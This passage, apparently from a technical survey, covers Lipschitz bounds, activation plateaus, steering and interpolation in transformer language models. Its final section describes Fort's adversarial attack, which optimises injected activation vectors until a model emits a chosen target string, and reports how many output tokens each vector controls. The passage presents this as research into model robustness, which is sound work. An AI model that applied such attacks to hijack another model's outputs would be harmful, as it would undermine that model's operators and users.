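Here $S$ is any group of tokens and $p(S)$ is its combined weight. The factor $\theta$ is 1 if the tokens can be split into two groups with half the weight each, and 0 only if one token has all the weight. In three early training runs of a 774-million-parameter model similar to GPT-2, the average largest weight at a position rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median of Emadi's lower bound on $\theta$ stayed near 1 in every sampled layer. Attention had become more concentrated, but most of its weight could still be divided almost evenly. These measurements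 cover only softmax and only early training, so they do not show that whole layers are near their worst case.

### Claims that rest on a product of constants

Several papers use the existence of a whole-network constant as a premise without calculating it. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, want to improve simple word-prediction models by sharing statistics between contexts with similar embeddings. They first prove that if two final hidden states $f$ and $f'$ are close, so are the next-word distributions. Leaving out an error term, their bound on the KL divergence between the two is

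$$\text{KL} \le 2L\,\|f - f'\|,$$

where $L$ is the length of the longest row of the unembedding matrix. This is sound, because each logit moves by at most $L\|f-f'\|$, although the result is generous. In the toy model $L$ is about 2.24, so a step of 0.1 from $h = (1.0, 0.5)$ gives a limit of 0.45. The actual divergence is at most about 0.0025.

A corollary extends the result from the final hidden state back to the word embeddings. For transformers, it requires inputs of bounded length and multiplies one constant per layer, but it gives no value for the product. If the product were $8 \times 10^{22}$ and $L$ were 5, the embeddings of two prompts would have to lie within about $10^{-25}$ of each other to guarantee a divergence below 0.1. The embeddings of different words are a fixed distance apart that is larger than this, so the guarantee would never apply to two different prompts.

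The experiments do not depend on the product. Balasundaram and colleagues used bigram models, which predict each word from the previous word alone, and set the constant to 5 after looking at the lengths of the word embeddings. On Wikipedia text, borrowing statistics from 50 similar words lowered perplexity from about 700 to 520 for a basic model and from about 310 to 295 for a stronger classical one. This supports the idea that words with similar embeddings tend to precede similar words. It is not evidence about the smoothness of a transformer, because even the runs with GPT-2's embeddings did not use the rest of GPT-2.

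In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) use the product differently, in work on mixing two models. They average the weights of an "Instruct" model, which answers briefly, and a "Thinking" model, which reasons at length. A coefficient $\lambda$ sets the mix, from 0 (all Instruct) to 1 (all Thinking). On 50 mathematics problems, they recorded the hidden state at the token that starts the reasoning. Its position along its main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.974 with $\lambda$, and equal steps in $\lambda$ gave roughly equal steps along the hidden state's path.

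To explain this, Yang and colleagues prove that the final hidden state moves by at most $C\,|\lambda - \lambda'|$ when the coefficient changes from $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$. $C$ includes the product of the Lipschitz constants of all later layers, but the proof requires only that $C$ be finite. From this bound, they derive the continuous path, the high correlation and the even spacing.

The theorem establishes only continuity, which would hold without $C$ because every operation in the network is continuous. As the tanh example showed, an upper limit on speed cannot explain even spacing. A path can also satisfy the bound while turning back on itself, which would lower the correlation. The theorem would hold even for a pair of models whose mixture switched abruptly from one behaviour to the other at $\lambda = 0.5$.

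Their own results include something close to such a switch. For two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| $\lambda$ | Responses with thinking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 85.3% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 89.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 88.2% |

Accuracy rises fairly steadily up to 0.7, but the share of responses with thinking goes from none to all between 0.3 and 0.7. Both patterns are compatible with the same finite $C$, so a finite $C$ is not enough to infer that a behavior changes gradually. These experiments change the weights rather than a hidden state, but the inference would have the same gap in either case.

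### Training under a Lipschitz limit

Another approach is to keep the Lipschitz constant small throughout training. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text and constrained the weight matrices after every training step. They removed normalisation and instead bounded the activations by limiting the embeddings and weights.

They also replaced the usual residual connection, $x + \text{block}(x)$, with

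$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\text{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If the block has a constant of 1, so does the whole expression, at any depth. Attention needed a change as well, and they divided the dot products by the query length instead of its square root. With inputs of RMS 1, this gives attention a constant that does not depend on sequence length.

The strictest model had a Lipschitz bound of 10 but predicted far fewer tokens correctly than the baseline, a transformer tuned for fast training. Loosening the limit on how much the weight matrices could stretch vectors raised accuracy but made the bound vastly larger. The table shows each model's next-token accuracy, along with its largest activation on a batch of about 393,000 tokens.

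| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight limit 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 | 0.7 billion |
| Weight limit 8, hard cap | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 71 | 0.7 billion |
| Weight limit 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 | 0.7 billion |
| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 | 0.7 billion |
| Weight limit 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 | 2.8 billion |
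| Tuned baseline | none computed | 39.4% | 148,480 | 0.7 billion |

The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much text to do so. Newhouse and colleagues call the baseline non-Lipschitz. This is true of its attention layers, but the complete model has a finite Lipschitz constant if its normalisation uses a positive $\epsilon$.

The table lists upper bounds, so it doesn't establish that a good language model must have a large Lipschitz constant. A model with a bound of $10^{264}$ may have a far smaller true constant. Newhouse and colleagues suspect this is the case, because the activations in their models stay well below the worst case that the calculation assumes. The experiment shows only that nobody has yet certified a small constant for a competitive transformer by this method.

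Tight Lipschitz bounds reduce performance less in small networks. A model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger reference model that may have been poorly tuned. Two plain feed-forward image classifiers both had about 45 percent accuracy, but their bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept its accuracy under larger deliberate changes to the images.

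A bound also depends on the scale of the logits, which limits what we can learn from it. Dividing every logit of the last constrained model by $10^{264}$ would reduce its bound to 1 without changing any greedy choice. But it would also make the next-token distribution almost uniform, so sampled text would become random.

The design in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* avoids accumulation across layers by subtracting the attention update instead of adding it. With the other tokens $y_j$ fixed, the layer maps a query vector $x$ to

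$$x - \eta\sum_j P_j\,Ay_j, \qquad P_j \propto e^{x^\top Ay_j},$$

and the step size $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by the largest value of $|Ay_j|^2$. The same matrix $A$ produces the scores and the values. The Jacobian is $I - \eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights, the quantity that makes ordinary attention steep. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and the largest $|Ay_j|^2$, so those of $I - \eta C$ lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot lengthen a step.

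For fixed tokens 0, 10 and −10 with $A = 1$, the largest allowed step size is 0.02. The variance at $x = 0$ is 66.7, so the layer's slope there is $1 - 0.02 \times 66.7$, or about −0.33. On bounded inputs, a stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The paper proves that these transformers, with enough width and depth, can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and Lipschitz in the context. The theorem covers bounded inputs and single-number outputs. It shows that the architecture is flexible enough to approximate such functions, but training might still fail to find good weights. The theorem also doesn't establish how well a function with a small Lipschitz constant can predict text.

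### From logits to text

Generated text can change abruptly however small the Lipschitz constant of the logits is. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 5.00 and 4.99, and an edit to the hidden state raises the second by 0.02. Greedy decoding now picks the second token. If these were the only candidates, the first token's probability would have fallen only from 50.25 to 49.75 percent. With a smaller Lipschitz constant, a larger edit is needed to cause the switch, but the switch is just as abrupt.

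When an edit changes which token is chosen, the new token's embedding enters the model at the next step. Its distance from the replaced token's embedding is fixed, however small the edit, so the difference at the next step may be many times larger than the edit. Every later token can depend on that difference.

Rounding errors provide a natural test of this, because they act like tiny unplanned edits. In the *Vega-Fafnir* comparison, 90 of 150 texts diverged within 128 tokens. If the chance of a switch had been the same at every token, it would have been about 0.7 percent. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand pairs of texts would still match after 1,000 tokens. The real chance varies, since some positions have one obvious continuation and others have several.

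Making an edit smaller mostly delays the first token that differs. Suppose the top two logits are less than 0.2 apart at 2 percent of positions, with the gaps spread evenly over that range. An edit that moves every later logit by up to 0.1 can change the top token only at those positions, about one in 50. An edit a tenth as large, which moves the logits by up to 0.01, can do so at only about one position in 500, but the first change still replaces a whole token.

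The distribution over sampled texts behaves better than any single text. Emadi's result about softmax also applies to next-token probabilities. If no logit moves by more than $\eta$, the absolute changes in the probabilities sum to at most $\eta/T$ at temperature $T$. Half of this sum, called the total variation distance, is the largest possible change in the probability of any set of tokens. Over $n$ sampled tokens these distances add up to at most

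$$\frac{n\,\eta}{2T},$$

provided the limit $\eta$ holds for every possible continuation. With $\eta = 0.02$ and a temperature of 1, the distribution over texts of 10 tokens changes by at most 10 percentage points in this sense. At 100 tokens the limit reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing.

For a fixed length and a positive temperature, the distribution over texts in a pre-norm model is therefore a Lipschitz function of the hidden state. Sampling many texts from each hidden state and comparing the proportions of different answers can reveal gradual changes that a single greedy decoding would hide.

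This applies to plain sampling, but top-k and top-p sampling reintroduce the jumps. Suppose the logits are 5.00, 4.00 and 3.99 and the decoding rule keeps the two most likely tokens. The second token has a probability of about 27 percent and the third has a probability of zero. Raising the third logit by 0.02 makes the third token replace the second, so its probability jumps from zero to about 27 percent.

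Very smooth logits can even make a correct text more fragile. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, consider two prompts of length $n$ that differ in one token before the last. For a fixed transformer with $L$ layers, they prove that the final outputs differ by at most a constant times

$$\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}.$$

Each attention weight in a prompt of length $n$ is at most of order $1/n$, which dilutes the effect of changing one token, and each further layer can increase that effect by only a logarithmic factor. The difference in the logits therefore goes to zero as the prompt grows. In arithmetic, however, changing one digit usually changes the answer, so the model has to choose different tokens from almost identical logits. The chosen token's lead over the alternatives must then shrink as well, and Qiao and colleagues conclude that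 no single transformer can solve such problems at every length with a fixed minimum lead.

The theorem describes a limit far beyond the length of real prompts. With two layers, the expression falls from about 0.007 at 1,000 tokens to 0.000014 at a million, but with 52 layers it keeps rising until the prompt reaches about $10^{22}$ tokens. The theorem also does not cover an edit at the last position, which attention does not dilute because the residual stream carries it directly to the logits.

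## What happens between two real hidden states

The bounds so far describe worst cases, so they don't show how a model responds when the hidden states that real text produces are edited. Several groups have measured this by moving a hidden state along a path and recording the output at each step. Often the output barely changes near a real hidden state, then changes abruptly partway to another one. Researchers call the neighbourhood where the output barely changes an activation plateau or a stable region.

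### From "very" to "in"

The experiment closest to latent-space traversal comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. One of their prompts is "The house at the end of the street was very", and the model's top prediction for the next word is "quiet". The second prompt ends in "in" instead of "very", and the top prediction is "a". They ran each prompt through the first layer and recorded the hidden states at the last position, $A$ and $B$. They then replaced $A$ with a mixture of the two and let the remaining layers run as usual. If $F(X)$ is the hidden state after the last layer when $X$ takes the place of $A$, they measured

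$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A))\|$$

at 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and divided the result by $d(1)$. The prompts differ only in their last token, so the hidden states at all earlier positions are the same. At $\alpha = 1$ the model therefore computes exactly what it would compute for the second prompt.

In the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, the curve was nearly flat at first, jumped, and was then nearly flat again up to $B$. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions changed in a similar way, so the jump also affected the model's output.

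Other pairs gave almost straight lines, including one whose prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues conclude that such prompts probably share a stable region. However, a straight line has no plateau, and dividing by $d(1)$ removes the size of the total change. If the total is small, the two prompts may well share a region, but the normalised curve looks the same when the total is large.

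They chose these pairs by hand. For a larger test, they sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and ran them through five Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models. In untrained OLMo models it was close to a straight line, and it became steeper during training. This change levelled off sooner in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. An untrained transformer has the same attention layers as a trained one, so the architecture alone does not produce the jumps.

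They also mapped the plane through three real hidden states, colouring each point by how closely its output resembled the output at each of the three states. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. After training on 2.75 trillion tokens, the map of OLMo-7B had separate patches with sharp borders.

These regions are large compared with the pieces into which a network's nonlinear functions divide the space. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last feed-forward layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two ends of a path that seemed to cross only one region boundary. When Janiak and colleagues edited the hidden state after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of after the first layer, the curve was smoother but still rose sharply near the middle.

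It is less clear what the regions represent. On the normalised scale, where a straight line has a slope of 1 everywhere, pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while pairs with a slope above 10 somewhere had different last tokens. Janiak and colleagues take this as evidence that the regions correspond to meaning, but two passages from unrelated books that both end in "the" need not mean similar things. A simpler explanation is that a hidden state after one layer still mostly encodes its own token.

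When the two passages are unrelated, the far end of the path is also artificial, because no text would produce it. The last position holds the hidden state from the second passage, but the later layers still attend to the first passage at all earlier positions.

### Real hidden states and imitations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had reported plateaus a few months earlier in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They were testing a prediction about superposition, the theory that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions are then only nearly perpendicular, so each active feature adds a little noise along many others. The prediction was that a network that computes with such features should suppress small amounts of noise.

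When a hidden state near the start of GPT-2 small was rotated in a random direction without changing its length, the KL divergence between the original and new next-token distributions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. A 40-degree rotation moves a vector by 68 percent of its own length, so these plateaus are wide. When the starting point was instead a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states, the divergence began to rise immediately.

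Some of the flatness comes from measuring the change with KL divergence. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a step-shaped KL curve even when they moved the final hidden state in a straight line just before the unembedding, where the logits respond almost linearly. This can happen because KL divergence may rise slowly at first even when the logits change steadily. For example, if the gap between the logits of two candidate tokens falls steadily from 5 to −5, the KL divergence from the starting distribution reaches only about 1 percent of its final value a quarter of the way along, and about 13 percent halfway.

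Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured distances between hidden states in the last layer. On this measure, the output of GPT-2 small moved at a roughly constant, fairly low rate over about the first 30 percent of a path between two real hidden states, and changed fastest 52 percent of the way along on average. Because the output was already moving before the jump, "plateau" is a slight exaggeration, at least for this model. The difference between real and random starting points also appeared with this measure, so it doesn't depend on the KL divergence.

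They also tried to imitate real hidden states using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of learned directions, called latents. Replacing each latent of a real hidden state with another that occurs about equally often gave poor imitations. The imitations improved when they also preserved the angles between the strongest latent and the others. Moving a real hidden state towards one of these better imitations changed the output almost as soon as moving it towards another real hidden state. But the better imitations had weaker plateaus around them than real hidden states, and were about as sensitive as random vectors with the right mean and covariance.

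In newer and larger models, real hidden states are instead distinguished by how the output changes between them. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved a hidden state around a full circle centred on the origin, which keeps its length constant, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed with the angle. Real hidden states lay in slow regions, where the output changed little, but so did synthetic states drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. On circles through two real states, there was usually a barrier between them where the output changed quickly, whereas two synthetic states usually shared one slow region. The height of this barrier alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an area under the ROC curve between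 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

So a slow region in these models does not prove that a hidden state is realistic. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose, because Heimersheim and Mendel measured the effect on the final output, while Finlayson and colleagues usually measured the effect after only a few layers.

### How small effects add up over layers

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the jumps through GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, rotated one prompt's hidden state into the other's, and recorded the results at every later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary between them sharper with each layer. Starting the path later in the network gave a gentler curve, mainly because fewer layers remained.

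Modest distortions can accumulate into a jump over several layers. Suppose a hidden state lies a fraction $t$ of the way from one endpoint to the other, and each layer changes that fraction to $3t^2 - 2t^3$. This function moves points towards the nearer endpoint, and its slope never exceeds 1.5. After five layers, a point that started 40 percent of the way along is only 3 percent of the way along. The slope at the midpoint is then $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, which equals the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Near the endpoints, the layers shrink differences almost to zero.

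Shinkle and Heimersheim then tested which sublayers cause the effect. They replaced the output of every attention sublayer with its average over the whole path, so attention could no longer respond to the edit. The curves hardly changed. When they did the same to the feed-forward sublayers, the plateaus disappeared.

Shinkle and Heimersheim acknowledge that attention can still behave like a switch, but they did not find it doing so here. Their evidence comes from example prompts in one older model. Finlayson and colleagues provide some support from current models. They found the slow regions even after removing all context except a marker at the start of the sequence, leaving very few tokens to attend to.

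Normalisation was not necessary either, since a version of GPT-2 Large retrained to work without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves. It may still contribute in the ordinary model, because the hidden states got shorter near the boundary and normalisation is steeper for shorter vectors. The Jacobian norms of the feed-forward sublayers also peaked at the boundary. The peaks looked narrower in later layers, partly because earlier layers had already pushed most points on the path towards the two ends.

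### Some directions matter more than others

The width of a plateau depends on the direction of the edit. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2's output changed sooner when they moved a hidden state towards another real one than when they moved it towards a random one. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because work with Lee suggested that the choice of random comparison might explain most of the difference.

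The same choice affected research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Replacing a hidden state with its SAE reconstruction had seemed abnormally damaging because it changed the model's predictions more than a random vector at the same distance from the original state did. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, Lee and Heimersheim found that the damage was not unusually large compared with that from more realistic random vectors.

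Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a test that depends less on this comparison. Instead of asking whether one direction is more sensitive than a random one, they ask whether two directions are more sensitive than mixtures of them. They rotate a hidden state $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ while keeping its length fixed:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,u,$$

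where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $a$. They usually make the edit after layer 2 and measure how far the hidden state moves at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement exceeds a threshold. The threshold for each pair of directions is half the largest movement that the less responsive one can produce by itself.

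The experiments test three kinds of candidate feature: contrastive directions, frequently active SAE latents, and directions optimised to have a large effect on a later layer. The contrastive direction for gender, for example, is the average hidden state for sentences such as "He ran home" minus the average for sentences such as "She ran home". The 33 contrastive directions cover 14 concepts such as wealth and tense, 10 human languages and 9 programming languages.

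Next, they make two directions perpendicular to each other and rotate the hidden state towards mixtures of them, $u = \cos(\varphi)\,u_1 + \sin(\varphi)\,u_2$. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions, they fit the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

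With $p = 2$, the boundary of the plateau is an ellipse, and mixtures are no less sensitive than the pure directions. A network that responded linearly would give this result if the two directions had perpendicular effects on the output, because the squared effects would add. As $p$ increases, the boundary bulges outward and approaches a rectangle. In the limit, each direction has its own threshold, and a mixture has no effect until one of its parts reaches its threshold.

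The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Frequently active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Found by optimising for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random real hidden states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
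| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

Differences between random real hidden states are the strictest control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim construct them the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept. The exponents for contrastive directions also stayed above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Yi, Aya, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, and when the researchers changed the layers, threshold or distance measure. When they gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

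The effect is consistent but small. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture breaks it at about 31.5 degrees. If the thresholds were fully independent, the mixture would break it at 45 degrees.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim read this as evidence of error correction. A network that uses superposition has to respond to genuine features but not to small amounts of noise spread over many of them. An exponent of 2 would not allow this, because the response would depend on a quadratic form, which can single out at most as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions. They expect the true exponent to be higher than 2.3, since contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions and fell to between 2.3 and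 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

This artificial network tests the method more than the theory, because its activation function, the cube of tanh, is almost flat near zero and so suppresses small signals by design. Language models might have plateaus for other reasons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that training may make models robust, or that later layers may push unusual hidden states back towards a curved surface on which real ones lie. Searching for directions with a high exponent also found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature.

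### The disagreement about Gemma

Janiak and colleagues mention similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". They give no curves for Gemma and don't name the version. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, however, describe plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, their main model.

Janiak and colleagues moved a hidden state in a straight line towards that of another prompt. This shortens the vector in between, by about 29 percent at the midpoint if the endpoints are equally long and perpendicular. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead kept the vector's length constant and rotated it towards a concept. They also measured the result one layer earlier, because they consider the last layer atypical.

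More importantly, the two papers summarise the curves differently. Janiak and colleagues look for a sharp jump between two flat stretches. A plateau-breaking angle only records where the response crosses a threshold, and even a straight line would cross one. The exponent describes the shape of the boundary, not how flat the interior is. An exponent above 2 in Gemma-2-9B is therefore compatible with a curve too gradual for Janiak and colleagues to count as a jump. Running both tests on the same version of Gemma would show how much of the disagreement is real.

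### Crossing a boundary on purpose

Some of these experiments also generated text from the edited hidden states. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "The other day I met someone who". When they rotated the hidden states 30 degrees towards poverty, the model continued with a man who had no money for food. When they rotated them by the same angle towards a mixture of poverty and femininity, it wrote about a homeless woman. Both continuations were fluent, but each is only a single example.

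Finlayson and colleagues propose that this kind of editing, known as steering, works by moving a hidden state from one slow region into another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two such regions along a direction associated with refusing requests. Moving the hidden state into the refusal region at just the first token of the answer made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

They tested the idea more thoroughly with languages. Along the direction from English to Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B, they found two slow regions with a fast stretch between them. The most likely next token was usually English in the first region and Chinese in the second. They then set the strength of each edit so that the edited hidden state landed at the slowest point of the second region.

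On 10,000 tokens of web text, 77.9 percent of the resulting predictions were Chinese, compared with 74.8 percent for the best fixed strength. Choosing the ideal strength for every token would have given 82.4 percent. On Wikipedia text, the method improved on the fixed strength by only about one percentage point. The slow regions help predict where an edit works best, but a well-chosen fixed strength works nearly as well.

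### "Implicitly continuous" models

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*. They argue that models trained on discrete tokens learn to handle inputs that vary continuously, and distinguish two kinds of continuity.

Time continuity concerns how long a token lasts. Marro and colleagues treat a sentence as a function of time that keeps the value of one token's embedding for a while and then switches to the next. Ordinary text gives every token a duration of 1. For other durations $\tau_j$, attention becomes

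$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \tau_j\,e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}\,v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \tau_j\,e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}.$$

This is the same as adding $\ln \tau_j$ to the score of token $j$, so a duration of 0.1 lowers the score by about 2.3. The token positions also move closer together. No retraining is necessary.

In one test, Llama 3 8B had to say how many fruits a sentence mentions when the sentence consists of the word "apple" four times. As the four tokens were shortened, the most likely answer moved through 4, 3, 2 and 1. The test was repeated with 200 counting questions and six models. Each score was the number of different numbers that became the top answer at some duration, divided by the number of times the item appeared in the sentence. The average was 0.74, compared with 0.26 if the answer had never changed. Llama 2 13B scored highest, at 0.92, and Mistral 7B lowest, at 0.47.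 A similar test on the number of steps in a tutorial gave 0.67, compared with 0.22 if the answer had never changed.

Marro and colleagues also shortened one of the numbers in an addition. When the "13" in "The sum of 24 and 13 is" is shortened, the model may treat it as a single digit and predict an answer that starts with 2 instead of 3. Across all the models, the predictions followed this pattern in 79 percent of the cases where the model got the original sum right. For Llama 3, the figure was only 26 percent. They note that Llama 3 reads a two-digit number as a single token, so there is no separate digit that shortening could remove.

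These results show that the models give sensible answers to inputs they never saw in training, but they are weaker evidence about how language models represent language. Marro and colleagues compare the results with a "discrete interpretation" in which the answer stays at 4 whatever the duration. However, shortening a token reduces its attention weight, and there is no obvious reason for the answer to stay constant when the weights on the words being counted fall to as little as a tenth of their normal values relative to other tokens.

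Space continuity is closer to latent-space traversal. The input may contain an embedding that belongs to no token, such as a point between "apples" and "bananas". When Marro and colleagues asked Llama 3 whether the fruit at such points was red, its answer shifted gradually from "yes" to "no". When they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer was "yes" along the whole path. Given a sentence about Alice buying some of it, the model continued as it would for an ordinary noun. The path therefore satisfies the coverage assumption for these prompts.

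For a point between apples and bananas, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral gave the most common colour as green. Marro and colleagues infer that the models know of a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that green is plausible for both apples and bananas. Suppose a model gives apples a 60 percent chance of being red, 30 percent green and 1 percent yellow, and gives bananas 70 percent yellow, 20 percent green and 1 percent red. If the logits at the halfway point are the average of the two, green is about three times as likely as either red or yellow. When Marro and colleagues asked models to repeat the word at an intermediate point, the only tokens with high probability were related to apples or bananas, which also fits this explanation.

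To measure how gradual the changes are, they interpolated between 50 pairs of objects in 40 steps, with four yes-or-no questions per pair. They took the steepest slope of the answer's score along the path and divided it by the score's range. A slope along one path gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, though they describe it as an estimate. Dividing by the range also inflates tiny fluctuations when the answer hardly changes, such as when the question is whether apples and bananas are fruit. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 had the steepest changes, and the other models, including Gemma 1, were similar to one another. Versions of Gemma can therefore differ in how abruptly they respond, which may be relevant to the exception that Janiak and colleagues mention.

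Marro and colleagues' results are consistent with the work on plateaus, because two probabilities can cross smoothly even if most of the change happens over a short stretch. Marro and colleagues also chose pairs of closely related words, such as apples and bananas or cats and dogs. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight lines too for closely related prompts.

The experiments also differ in what they edit and measure. Marro and colleagues changed an embedding in the middle of a question, so the edit had to reach the last position through attention, and they measured the probabilities of a few answers. Janiak and colleagues changed the hidden state at the last position and measured the whole final hidden state. For a closer comparison, one could repeat Marro and colleagues' tests with a mixture of two unlike words, such as "very" and "in", and record the final hidden state as well as the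 answer probabilities.

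## What optimised embeddings and soft prompts show

Interpolation experiments test points on a path chosen in advance. In other experiments, researchers fix a desired output, feed the model continuous vectors alongside or in place of its token embeddings, and adjust those vectors by gradient descent until the output matches.

The results can concern either reach or slope. Reach is the range of outputs that some vector can produce, however far away that vector lies. Slope is how much the output changes after a small step. A function can have wide reach without a steep slope, or a steep slope without wide reach. In the toy model with four candidates, looking up the order has the highest logit at $h = (1, 0.5)$, escalating at $(0, 0)$, asking for clarification at $(-0.5, 2)$ and denying the request at $(-2, 0)$, so the model can reach every candidate. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 would lower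 its steepest slope from 2.80 to 0.0028 without changing any greedy choice. A function that switches back and forth between two words a thousand times over a short distance is very steep but reaches only two outputs.

### Forcing a model to write random text

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) tested whether changing the embeddings of a context could make a language model output a chosen string. Fort drew one random string of tokens as the context and another as the target, then added a vector to each of the first $a$ positions, just after the embedding layer. He used the Adam optimiser to adjust these vectors for 300 steps to make the target more likely. An attempt succeeded if greedy decoding then produced the target.

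For each number of changed positions, Fort recorded the target length $t_{\max}$ at which the success rate fell to 50 percent. It grew in proportion to the number of positions:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one changed vector can control. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, it was about 128 for random tokens. The number of controllable tokens fell to about $f\kappa$ when only a fraction $f$ of the vector's coordinates could be changed, and to $\kappa/n$ when the same vector had to work for $n$ different contexts and targets at once.

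To compare models, Fort counted bits. A vector of $d$ numbers, each stored in $p$ bits, gives the experimenter $dp$ bits to choose. Each output token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits to specify. The ratio

$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

is the number of input bits per controlled output bit. For Pythia-70M, the vector has $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ bits and controls 24.2 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, which gives a ratio of 21.7.

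| Model | Vector length $d$ | Tokens controlled per vector, $\kappa$ | Input bits per output bit, $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

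Fort calls the ratio remarkably constant. That is fair for the Pythia models, where it stays between 15 and 25, but Phi-1 needs about twice as many input bits as the least controllable Pythia model. Pythia-2.8B allows less control than Pythia-1.4B, even though its vectors are longer. The fixed limit of 300 steps may have held some models back more than others.

His explanation is that control depends on how many dimensions the experimenter can change and how many the target has. A classifier for small images might take 3,072 numbers as input and assign the image to one of 10 classes. With so many input dimensions and so few classes, the regions of all the classes tend to meet close to any given image, so a small change can cross into another region. A continuation of 100 tokens has vastly more possible values, too many for all their regions to border on one another, so most target strings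 have no region near a given starting point.

The changed vector could also control tokens far from it. In Pythia-70M, inserting up to 100 random tokens between the vector and the target made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about 8 tokens.

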